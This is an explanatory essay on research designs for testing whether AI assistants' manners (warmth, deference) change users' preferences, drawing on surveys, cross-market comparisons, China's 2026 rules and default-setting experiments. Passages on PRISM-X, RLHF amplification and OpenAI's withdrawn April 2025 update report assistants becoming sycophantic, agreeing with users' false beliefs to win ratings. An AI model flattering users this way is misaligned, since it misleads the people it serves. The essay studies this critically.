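Other polls ask about more human-like AI. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed the public on whether AI should behave like a person, and wrote that it knew of no earlier survey that had asked this directly. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public agreed more strongly with the statement that an AI with experiences of its own should behave with integrity, honesty and fairness than with the statement that people should care for it as they do for pets. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI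 for emotional or social purposes. It left out people who had tried this and stopped, whose expectations may have changed most.

The word "panel" can also mislead. All 5,119 adults whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in February belong to its standing panel, but its report on AI covers their answers at only one point in time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes itself as longitudinal, but its first round had 21 people and its second had 36, so at least 15 were new. The share of participants who considered AI at work "not cheating" rose from 57.1% to 69.4% between these first two rounds, but chance alone could easily produce a 12-point rise in groups that small.

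Repeated polls include the Sentience Institute's survey of moral attitudes to AI, with results from 2021 and 2023, and the bimonthly polls behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The bimonthly polls have reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

| Source | Subject | Design | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, *AI Usage* | What AI tools should be allowed to do | One sample | Norms at one date |
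| YouGov, trust poll | What people trust AI to do | One sample | Predictive expectations at one date |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | How an AI with experiences should behave and be treated | One survey of researchers and the public | Differences between the two groups |
| Rainie and Husser | Emotional and social use | One sample of current users | Differences among current users |
| Pew Research Center | Use and views of AI | Standing panel, one snapshot | Views at one date, and individual change if Pew asks the same members again |
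| Collective Intelligence Project | Use, trust and acceptable roles | Repeated samples | Change in totals, where questions repeat |
| Sentience Institute | Moral attitudes and expectations | Repeated poll | Change in totals |
| *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* | Whether using AI is cheating | Three small, differing groups | Very little about change |
| Annenberg | Effects and regulation of AI | Same people, two rounds | Who changed their views, but not on how assistants should behave |
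| Faller and colleagues | Use and perceptions of AI | Same people, six rounds | Whether views change when a person's use does |
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | Ideal AI behaviour | Same people, two rounds | Whether people stand by an earlier ideal |

The data from Faller and colleagues may be the best available for a within-person study, and their own analyses are still under way. The accompanying *database api reference* from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien shows that all six rounds include questions about how close people feel to their favourite AI and how credible they find it. A researcher could test whether people feel closer to their favourite after months of using AI more than they usually do. The researcher would first have to check whether each person's favourite was still the same product, because someone who switched from a dry assistant to a friendly one might report feeling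 closer without having changed themselves.

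## Comparing markets and people who move between them

In most panels, everyone's assistants change at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. People in another market can serve as one. A *market* here means any group of people who face the same choice of assistants, such as the residents of a country, the speakers of a language or the staff of a large employer. Two markets can have different leading assistants, defaults and laws on the same day. A scandal or new model that reaches both at once is a poor explanation for any difference between them.

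A difference in preferences between markets can have many causes besides the assistants people have used. Suppose that 70% of people in market A choose a deferential assistant, meaning one that goes along with what they want and seldom pushes back, and that 40% of people in market B do. Years of using deferential assistants may have changed what people in A want. But they may also have grown up with more formal manners, or speak a language in which contradiction sounds ruder. They may have less money for the paid plans that include a blunter assistant, or a law may stop assistants in A from giving firm opinions. Developers also tailor their products to each market. If a company made its assistant deferential in A because customers there asked for it, the product matches their taste because the company responded to it.

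Measuring the difference is harder across markets. The same model can behave differently in two languages, so researchers have to run their test prompts in both. People in different countries may also use the ends of a rating scale differently. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking people to choose between two replies, provided the translators make the warm reply equally warm in each language.

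### Japanese and English reactions to losing GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, people in many countries lost the same model within days. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Naito kept the window short because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without documentation, so later posts would have combined reactions to several versions.

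Naito and a language model, GPT-5-Thinking, separately sorted every post into one of six categories. A post counted as attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner, or expressed feelings about losing its personality. Technical complaints and passing jokes didn't count. The two sets of labels differed on 27 posts, and Naito chose the final category for each.

Attachment appeared in 58 of the Japanese posts (78.4%) and 29 of the English ones (38.2%). The odds were 5.88 times as high in the Japanese posts (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

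Naito attributes the difference to culture. Psychologists have proposed that people in East Asian cultures tend to understand themselves through their relationships, while people in Western cultures tend to see themselves as separate individuals. On this view, Japanese users grieved for a relationship while English-speaking users protested or joked. But Naito didn't measure how the writers saw themselves, or adjust for their age, sex or how they had used GPT-4o. Japanese users may have talked to it for company more often, and it may also have been warmer in Japanese than in English.

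Naito couldn't classify 31.6% of the English posts, often because they were memes or in-jokes, compared with 13.5% of the Japanese posts. Leaving out the unclassified posts raises the figures to 90.6% for Japanese and 55.8% for English, which narrows the gap only a little.

The coding rule is a bigger worry because it put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and the disputed Japanese posts were more often ambiguous in tone. If 15 of the 27 disputed posts were Japanese ones that Naito wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would be 58%, still well above the English one. But Lai counted attachment in only about 27% of English-language posts from the same protest. Differences in definitions and dates were enough to move the English figure by 11 points.

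None of these problems makes the gap disappear, and Naito presents the figures as descriptive. They can't show that GPT-4o shaped what users wanted, though, because both groups had been using it. To learn whether an assistant's manner changes what people want, researchers need markets where people have used assistants with different manners, for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

### Differences in supply that have nothing to do with taste

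Researchers who study the news have faced this problem for longer than those who study AI assistants. Conservative newspapers sell well in conservative places, either because papers cater to their readers' views or because readers come to agree with their papers.

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The more a newspaper's news pages used phrases that Republicans favored, the further right it scored.

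The politics of a paper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. The paper's owner explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant, and papers with the same owner still differed in slant according to their readers' politics. To check that the papers hadn't made their readers conservative, Gentzkow and Shapiro used surveys of churchgoing. Regular churchgoing predicts conservative politics, but a local paper's slant is unlikely to affect who goes to church. Slant still followed the part of local politics that churchgoing predicted. They conclude that newspapers may well influence beliefs, but that this explains only a small part of the differences between places.

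A researcher who finds that assistants are more deferential where people like deference should therefore suspect that developers have followed their users. To detect assistants shaping what users want, the researcher needs a difference in supply that arose by accident. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found such a difference in the numbering of television channels.

Fox News, a conservative American channel, started in the mid-1990s, when cable companies were upgrading their equipment and adding many new channels. The companies often numbered channels in the order they joined, so Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in another. The most popular channels had low numbers, so someone flicking up from one of them would reach Fox News much sooner on channel 25 than on channel 65.

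For each place further down the channel list, people watched about 0.174 fewer minutes of Fox News a week, and the Republican vote share in the 2008 presidential election was about 0.027 points lower. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 0.15 points per minute of weekly viewing. Economists call the channel number an *instrumental variable*, because it affects how people vote only by changing what they watch. After adjusting for Fox News viewing among satellite subscribers in the same area, Martin and Yurukoglu put the effect at 0.12 points per minute, or 0.3 points for the 2.5 extra minutes a week associated with a typical difference in channel number. Comparing only places within the same county gave similar estimates, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

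The method fails if cable companies gave Fox News lower channel numbers in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu found that its number did not predict a town's votes or political donations in 1996, before the channel could have had much influence. Satellite subscribers provide a second check, because they live in the same neighbourhoods as cable subscribers but see a national list of channels that doesn't depend on the local cable number. If Fox News had low numbers in places that already liked it, satellite subscribers there would have watched more of it too, but they didn't.

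People who watch Fox News vote Republican more often both because the channel persuades them and because Republicans like it. After using channel numbers to estimate how much Fox News persuades its viewers, Martin and Yurukoglu could use a statistical model to estimate how strong the taste for like-minded news must be to explain the rest of the pattern.

News channels influenced viewers' politics, and viewers also preferred channels that shared their politics. Watching a channel for an hour a week would move a viewer just over 5% of the way towards its politics in a year. In 2008, a viewer who shared Fox News's politics was about 45% more likely to watch it than MSNBC, a more liberal rival. The two effects reinforced each other, but slowly. In a ten-year simulation, they raised an index of political polarisation by about 2.5%, compared with less than 1% when the simulation left out viewers'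 taste for like-minded news.

Martin and Yurukoglu measured how people voted, not which channels they came to want. Their model assumes that people whose politics move closer to a channel's will then like the channel more, and a study of assistants would have to test that assumption. The model also assumes that people never react against a channel they watch, but people may well tire of an assistant's manner. The estimate applies to viewers whose viewing habits depended on a channel's number. These viewers probably had weaker political loyalties than most.

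A similar accident could happen with assistants. A phone maker might preinstall a warm assistant in one region and a plain one in another because its old contract expired earlier in the first region. Researchers could give people in both regions the same choice test. People whose phones are too old to run either assistant would correspond to the satellite subscribers. If their choices also differed between regions, the preinstalled assistant would not be the cause.

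Such a study would have to be very large, because many people ignore the assistant that comes with their phone. Suppose the default raises the share of people who mainly use the warm assistant by 10 percentage points, and using it makes each of those people 8 points more likely to choose warmth. The two regions would then differ by only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points, and detecting that difference would take about 60,000 people in each region.

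### Following people who move

The *movers design* studies people who move to a new market, where the products around them change at once but their past stays the same. *The evolution of brand preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) uses this design to study why a brand of packaged goods can lead in one part of the United States and trail in another. People who have just moved face the same shelves, prices and advertising as their neighbours, so if they still buy different brands, the reason is something they brought with them.

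Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. These preferences came from past experience and were highly persistent, and in simulations they could keep an early brand ahead for a long time. MacAskill and Davidson's argument about early choices of character depends on a similar effect for assistants. But developers replace their models every few months, while a brand of coffee may taste the same for decades. Shoppers have also often known a brand since childhood, but hardly any adults used chatbots as children.

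The same design would work with the two invented markets, where 70% of people in A and 40% in B choose a deferential assistant. Suppose people who move from A to B choose one 55% of the time on arrival and 46% of the time two years later. The share of the gap that has closed is

(70 − movers' share) / (70 − 40).

On arrival this is 15/30, or 50%. After two years it is 24/30, or 80%.

| Part of the gap | Size | Possible explanations |
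|---|---|---|
| Closes on arrival | 15 points | B's prices, defaults and laws; a new job with different tasks; movers who were never typical of A |
| Closes over two years | 9 points | Getting used to B's assistants; local norms; old subscriptions running out; unhappy movers going home |
| Still open | 6 points | Tastes formed by A's assistants; upbringing or personality; adjustment that isn't finished |

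Half the gap closes before the movers have spent much time with B's assistants, so a change of taste probably isn't the reason. Researchers can attribute half the difference between the markets to what is on sale only if the movers used to choose like everyone else in A. Perhaps just 55% of them chose a deferential assistant while they still lived there, because people who emigrate tend to be more independent. In that case the move itself changed nothing, and the movers started only 15 points above B. Their later, gradual fall to 46% closed 9 of those 15 points, or 60%. Without a measurement from before the move, researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

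An effect of B's assistants would appear in the nine points that close slowly, but those points could also close because some people go home. Suppose that 1,000 people moved and 550 of them chose a deferential assistant on arrival. If 200 people go home within two years, including 182 of those 550, then 368 of the remaining 800 choose a deferential assistant. The share falls from 55% to 46%, although nobody's preference has changed.

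Movers also learn from their new colleagues and friends. Someone who starts to prefer blunt advice after two years in B may have picked that up from them rather than from an assistant. If so, movers who rarely use an assistant should change about as much as those who use one every day. Heavy users may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a partial check.

The last six points would matter most to MacAskill and Davidson, because they could be the lasting effect of A's assistants. They could equally reflect fixed traits. A person who grew up somewhere that values politeness may want a polite assistant for life, whatever they have used. People who left A before it had any assistants can help distinguish these explanations, because they had the same upbringing without using A's assistants. If they also choose deferential assistants 46% of the time, A's assistants are probably not the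 reason. If they choose like B's locals, A's assistants become a more plausible cause, but these earlier emigrants have also had longer to adjust to B.

People who move from B to A provide another test. If exposure changes taste, they should gradually come to want more deference. If movers in both directions come to want less, something else is probably affecting everyone who moves.

These figures all describe what people choose from the options in their market. Giving movers the same choice test before the move, on arrival and two years later would remove the effect of differences in prices and defaults. If their choices on the test still changed suddenly, the change would need another explanation, such as new kinds of task.

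The practical difficulty is finding enough movers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining six points, researchers would need about 1,060 movers and the same number of locals. If 2% of a panel in A moved to B in a given year, the panel would need about 53,000 members to include that many movers.

### A rule that applies in one country

Governments can also change assistants in one market but not others. China did this with rules on humanlike AI services, which it issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

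Providers must now detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* adds that they must give users a convenient way to exit.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because much else was changing. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists several other measures from the same few weeks, including rules on ethics reviews that took effect on 2 April and draft rules on digital humans. Comparing China with one other country wouldn't remove the effect of those measures either.

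A *triple difference* uses two comparisons at once. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules don't cover services without continuing emotional interaction, such as customer service. So researchers could compare users of companion apps with people who use AI only for work, both in mainland China and somewhere the rules don't apply, such as Singapore. The figures here are invented and show the share of people who choose a warm style when everyone takes the same choice test.

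| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users, mainland China | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Work users, mainland China | 45% | 42% | −3 |
| Companion users, Singapore | 62% | 58% | −4 |
| Work users, Singapore | 44% | 43% | −1 |

In China, the change was −10 points for companion users and −3 for work users, a difference of −7. In Singapore, the changes were −4 and −1, a difference of −3. The estimated effect of the rules is −7 − (−3) = −4 points. Subtracting the work users' change removes anything that affected all AI users in China, such as general news about AI regulation. Subtracting Singapore's difference removes anything that affected companion users everywhere, such as a popular new model.

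The comparison would not remove the effect of something that affected only Chinese companion users, and two such influences are possible. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes users' emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent concern in the years before the rules. If that concern was already putting people off companions, their tastes would have been changing before July. The law may also change opinions directly. A person who hears that the government wants to curb dependence on chatbots may decide that affectionate chatbots are bad, without noticing any change in their own chatbot.

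A clean baseline would have to end before China published its draft rules in the last days of 2025, because the draft gave companies more than six months to prepare. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the rules might cover only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots, depending on how the authorities defined emotional interaction. Until enforcement makes the boundary clear, researchers can't be sure that people who use chatbots for work are unaffected.

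A companion app could also comply by interrupting long sessions while staying as affectionate as before, and the experiment would then test time limits rather than warmth. To tell whether an app's warmth had changed, researchers would need replies saved from the older versions, and it is too late to collect those from any app that has already changed. Newcomers to these apps could still be useful to study, because they will use companions under the new rules from their first day.

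The rules may offer a sharper comparison by age. The Hunan government's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) reports strict limits on what these services may generate for minors. People just under and just over 18 are otherwise much alike, so a difference in what they want could come from the difference in their AI companions. The comparison works only if the apps know their users' real ages.

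### When an employer or university picks the assistant

People change jobs and universities more easily than countries, and they usually keep their language and most of their surroundings when they change jobs or universities. Their institution may also have chosen the assistant for reasons unrelated to them, such as an existing software contract.

Suppose two analysts join the same bank in the same month. One comes from a firm that supplied a deferential assistant, the other from a firm that supplied a blunt one, and both now get the bank's assistant. With many such pairs, researchers can give everyone the same choice test in the first week and again a year later. If the two groups' choices differ in the first week and the gap shrinks over the year, that would suggest the old assistants had an effect that is fading. If the gap stays the same, it could be a lasting effect or a fixed difference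 between the kinds of people the two firms hire.

Firms may pick an assistant that suits their staff. A company whose staff enjoy arguing, for example, might buy a blunt one. Studying firms that change supplier helps with this problem, because the staff stay the same while the assistant changes.

This comparison is easier to run at universities. Suppose a university replaces a deferential assistant with a blunt one over the summer. In September all students have the blunt one, but second-years have already used the deferential one for a year. Researchers could then compare what second-years and new students want from an assistant. Second-years are also older and know the university better, so researchers would subtract the difference between the same two groups at a university that kept its assistant. This would also account for anything that changed for all students that year, but not for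 students who use other assistants at home.

The number of universities matters more than the number of students. Students at one university resemble each other and all get the same assistant, so adding more students from the same university soon stops helping. With *m* students from each university, the effective sample size is the total number of students divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the share of the variation in choices that lies between universities. For 20 universities with 200 students each and an *r* of 0.02, the 4,000 students provide about as much information as 800 independent ones. A study of two universities, however large, can't separate the assistants' effects from those of everything else that differs between the two.

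### The data such a study needs

Besides the usage records any panel needs, researchers need to know where each person lived or worked and when, and which language they used with their assistant. They also need the reason for each move, because someone who changed jobs to get away from a bad manager differs from someone whose office closed. Finally, they need results from the same choice test, taken once before the move and several times after it, both for people who moved and for people who stayed in each place. Employers hold some of these records and developers hold others, and combining them would require the consent of the people in them.

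No published study appears to have followed people between markets or institutions with different assistants and tested what they chose. Existing panels are too small to include enough movers. If 3% of the 530 people who returned for PRISM-X had moved abroad between rounds, there would be only about 16 to study. A large employer about to change its AI supplier could start such a study soonest, by giving its staff a choice test before the switch.

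## Whether effects on users change what companies build

A study of movers or of a new workplace assistant can show that using an assistant changed what individual people want. That change will affect what companies build only if it lasts, spreads to enough of the market and shows up in what developers measure. This must happen before competition corrects the developers' first choice.

Even if an assistant changes what its users want, the change may not affect what companies build. If users develop a preference for warm replies that fades in a week, it will be gone before the next model comes out. If a company with a tenth of the market shifts its own users' preferences by eight points, the average across all users shifts by only 0.8 points, unless those users influence other people. A developer that looks only at ratings of single replies may never notice a preference that takes months to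 form. A rival can also find out what people want today and build that.

### A model with two rates

A simple model shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, made up for this purpose rather than taken from a study. Put warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. Let p be the average warmth that users would choose, and a the average warmth of the assistants they use. Taste moves towards the assistants at a rate s, and the assistants move towards taste at a rate r:

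dp/dt = s(a − p)

da/dt = r(p − a)

So s is the strength of shaping and r is the strength of the market response. If we multiply the first equation by r and the second by s, then add them, the right-hand side is zero. The quantity rp + sa therefore never changes. Taste and supply approach each other until they meet at a common value L, where rL + sL must still equal the starting amount, rp₀ + sa₀. This gives

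L = (r p₀ + s a₀) / (r + s)

Suppose users start out wanting a warmth of 20 and developers launch at 60. With s = 0.02 and r = 0.18 a month, taste and supply meet at L = (0.18 × 20 + 0.02 × 60) / 0.2 = 24. If the developers had launched at 20, both would have stayed at 20, so launching at 60 raises the final level by 4 points, a tenth of the initial 40-point gap. If s equals r, taste and supply meet at 40, and the launch raises the final level by half the gap. The meeting point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so doubling both brings taste and supply to the same level sooner.

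MacAskill and Davidson's argument that early choices of character persist needs s to be a fair fraction of r. But the model also lets taste drift anywhere, and a sceptic would say that people have an underlying taste they keep returning to. Call it u, and add a steady pull towards it at rate k:

dp/dt = s(a − p) + k(u − p)

Taste and supply can now stop changing only where a = p, which makes the first term zero. The second term must then be zero too, so p = u regardless of what the developers chose first.

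It may wash out slowly, though. This table uses the same numbers as before, with u = 20 and k = 0.02 a month.

| Time since launch | Taste, no pull | Supply, no pull | Taste, with pull | Supply, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 year | 23.6 | 27.3 | 23.1 | 27.0 |
| 2 years | 24.0 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 5 years | 24.0 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 years | 24.0 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |

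The two versions differ by little more than a point for the first two years, so someone who watched only the market would struggle to tell a permanent effect from one that takes a decade to disappear.

### Estimating the rates

A randomised trial can estimate s because it fixes the warmth of each group's assistant. If the two assistants differ by 40 points in warmth and s is 0.02, the groups' tastes will differ by only about 1.5 points after eight weeks of use. Many trials would miss a difference that small, although the same s accounts for a tenth of the gap in the model.

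Data from the weeks after the trial can help researchers estimate k. Once both groups have the same assistant, the gap between their tastes shrinks at a rate of s + k, because the shared assistant draws both groups towards itself while the pull draws both towards u. If an eight-point gap shrinks to one point in eight weeks, s + k is about 1.1 a month. If seven points remain, it is about 0.07 a month. A gap could close quickly because the pull is strong or because the shared assistant quickly reshapes everyone. Researchers can separate the two by estimating s from the early weeks of the trial, or by leaving some participants without any assistant afterwards, so that only the pull acts on them.

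To estimate r, researchers would score each new version of an assistant on fixed prompts and survey users at the same dates about what they want. If users want a score of 20 and the assistant's score falls from 60 to about 53 in a month, it has closed about 7 of the 40 points between them, so r is about 0.18. Developers also change an assistant's manner to make it safer or cheaper, so the best evidence would come from a change in users' tastes caused by an outside event. For example, after a scandal about an affectionate chatbot in one country, researchers could measure how soon assistants there became less affectionate.

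Developers can act fast. OpenAI withdrew its flattering April 2025 update within days, and in 2026 it adjusted the style of ChatGPT's everyday model six times between 22 January and 28 May, about once every three weeks. In its release notes, OpenAI described the February version as more measured and said that a 3 March update, which cut caveats, directly reflected user feedback. Another update that month removed teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". The May change of default model reduced gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). These dates show how often the company can respond, but not how large each change was or how far the assistant had been from what users wanted.

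A company may adjust its models to tastes that the average user doesn't share. OpenAI says that feedback on GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.2. That feedback came from a subset of paying users, but free users got the new model too. A change in taste could therefore influence developers before it had spread far, if the people it affected complained loudly enough.

### Training a model on people's ratings

An experiment can also study the market response separately from shaping. In PRISM-X, whose survey results appeared earlier, Kirk and colleagues used participants' 2023 ratings of models to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta had already tuned on human preferences. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a profile of each participant. In 2025 the participants compared both versions with the original model, without knowing which was which.

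Training made the model more sycophantic, relationship-seeking and specific. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.4 scored the trained versions' replies 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking and 0.46 points higher for specificity than replies from the versions without this training. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the original and the individual version 5.78 points above it.

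Flattery was probably not the main reason. Among replies of similar length, each extra point of specificity went with 4.88 more rating points, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed gives a rough estimate of 2.2 points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking, though this treats associations as causes. The trained versions also wrote longer replies, which participants tended to choose.

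The experiment is direct evidence that training on users' preferences can make an assistant more agreeable and more companionable, at least in one small model. Kirk and colleagues call this an amplification-reward cycle, because people again rewarded the traits that training had strengthened. But the experiment does not show that the changed assistant then changes what people want. Participants spent less than an hour with the models, and the researchers acknowledge they did not test longer-term effects.

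Training of this kind can *mirror* people's short-term taste, reproducing it at about its original strength, or *amplify* it, so that a slight preference becomes a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when amplification happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a reward score fitted to people's choices between replies. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

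Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. When raters compare the two replies, 55% prefer the one that agrees. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the agreeing reply then has a reward ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2 higher than the correction. If β is how strongly training favors higher reward, the trained model agrees 55% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters. With the same rater preferences, it agrees 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10.

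The effect also depends on the model's starting point. If it had agreed 1% of the time before training, β = 10 would raise that to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models drifted towards it. They also derive a penalty on agreement that a developer can subtract from the reward, which makes it possible to train on ratings without increasing sycophancy.

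PRISM-X can't show how much of its increase was mirroring rather than amplification, because the researchers didn't vary the strength of training. They could train several versions at different strengths and let people choose between them blind. If people preferred a mildly trained version to a strongly trained one, the strong training would have gone further than they wanted. PRISM-X gives no sign of this, since more sycophantic replies still earned higher ratings. But what people like in an hour may differ from what they would choose after a month. In the four-week trial of warm and cold models, for example, the warm models' lead in engagement shrank with use.

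This matters for the two-rate model, which assumes that developers move towards what users want. Suppose they aim 10 points above it, because they train on ratings of short exchanges. If b is this overshoot, supply comes to rest at p + b, and taste comes to rest where s × b = k(p − u), so

p = u + s × b / k

With s and k both 0.02 and u = 20, users end up wanting a warmth of 30 and getting 40. With a pull ten times as strong, they end up wanting 21 and getting 31. In both cases the developers' first choice still stops mattering, but how they measure preference has a permanent effect. Even if the sceptic is right that early choices of character fade, companies could still change what people want by repeatedly training on the wrong signal.

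### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The pull k is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because researchers have to follow people after their exposure ends. In the closest large experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users of X for about seven weeks in 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered posts and added some from other accounts. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds.

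Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who were switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the first effect.

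One explanation is that the algorithm's effect lasts. It showed people more posts from conservative political activists, and some people began following those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had newly used the algorithm for seven weeks with the feeds of those who had not used it. They found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among the new users. Someone who later switched the algorithm off would keep seeing such posts.

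The other explanation is selection. People who had left the default may differ from those who kept it in ways that make them react differently to the same posts. The results held up after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they say unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. The experiment also didn't test persistence directly by switching the algorithm on for a random group and then off again for the same people.

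Studies of withdrawn assistants can miss the assistants' effects on users. If a company replaces a warm assistant with a plain one and users' tastes don't change, the warm assistant may still have shaped those tastes long before, and the effect may have lasted after the replacement.

The analogy is weaker evidence that taste itself persists. Following new accounts changed what people were shown, so their exposure never fully ended, and we can learn little about the model's k from the experiment. An assistant's saved memories can similarly preserve its old manner after the default changes. A study could clear the saved memories for a random half of users and check whether any lasting effect disappears. The X study also measured political opinions rather than which feed people wanted, and it found no effect on party identification.

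### Settings and defaults

Users can also adjust an assistant's character themselves. In ChatGPT, the style they pick in settings applies to every chat, including existing ones, according to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*. In the model, such a menu gives each user their own, very fast r. Someone who wants 20 and gets 60 can fix it in a minute, before the assistant has had time to change their taste. If everyone did this, the developers' first choice would hardly matter.

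But many people never open the menu, and for them the default is the assistant's character. Exposure to the default may also influence the people who do open it. If a control offers "more" or "less" warmth than the default, someone who asks for less warmth from a very warm assistant may still get a warmer one than someone who asks for more from a plain one. OpenAI also notes that a saved memory can override the style a user has picked.

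OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people change their personality setting, and the figures for other defaults vary widely. In the X study, 24% of active users had left the default feed. About half of paying Claude users' use was of a model they had to select themselves. Few ChatGPT users seem to have selected reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem. When GPT-5 began sending some messages to such models automatically, their use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder.

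OpenAI later reversed that default for free users and those on its cheapest plan, saying that feedback from these users showed they preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that the new default was also the cheapest model in its series. Users' preferences may therefore not have been the only reason for the change. The episode shows that a default can multiply use of a model without any change in what people want.

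Experiments on search engines have gone further in separating the reasons people keep a default. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group switched to Microsoft's Bing.

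The researchers offered a second group $10 to make Bing their default for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. Of the Google users in this group, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing, so at least about 19% of the group's Google users switched. Of those who kept Bing, 66% told the researchers it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The first answer suggests that people learned how good Bing was, while the second could mean either that they became practised at using it or that their tastes changed.

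A third group got $10 to switch to Bing for two days and heard nothing more about it. Among those who agreed, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. But 42% of the people who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered, while 38% said they preferred Bing. Usage figures alone would not have distinguished these two groups.

The experiment also shows that a tiny change in preference can move a large share of a market. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after using it for two weeks. Many people were close to indifferent, so a small shift was enough to change their choice. An effect on taste that looks negligible in a trial could still affect what companies find worth building if users are equally indifferent between a warm assistant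 and a plain one, but probably not if they have strong preferences.

### A randomised-default test

The same approach would work for an assistant's personality. A company would randomly give new users a warm or a plain default, with the same settings menu available to everyone. A third group would have to choose a style at sign-up. After two months, everyone would use each style for a few days and then have to choose one. These invented figures show the share of each group using the warm style.

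| Group | Just before the choice screen | After the choice screen |
|---|---|---|
| Warm default | 85% | 50% |
| Plain default | 12% | 42% |
| Had to choose at sign-up | 44% | 45% |

The gap between the two default groups falls from 73 points to 8. So 65 points came from people who had left the setting alone and changed it once the screen made them choose. The remaining 8 points are the lasting effect of which default people had. Unfamiliarity with the other style is unlikely to explain much of that effect, because everyone had recently tried both. The third group shows roughly what people choose without a default, although two months with the style they picked will have influenced them too.

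The screen should show sample replies rather than offer "more" or "less" warmth, so that all groups choose from the same starting point. The company would also need to stop old memories from changing how each style behaves. To find out whether the 8 points last, it could then give users a neutral assistant for a period and show them the choice screen again.

Only a developer can run this test on its own product, but outside researchers could build a chat app with two personalities and pay people to use it, much as Allcott and colleagues studied Google and Bing through a browser extension. Participants should be paid whether or not they keep the default personality. Otherwise the test would measure how much money it takes to get people to keep a personality, rather than how many people leave the default unchanged.
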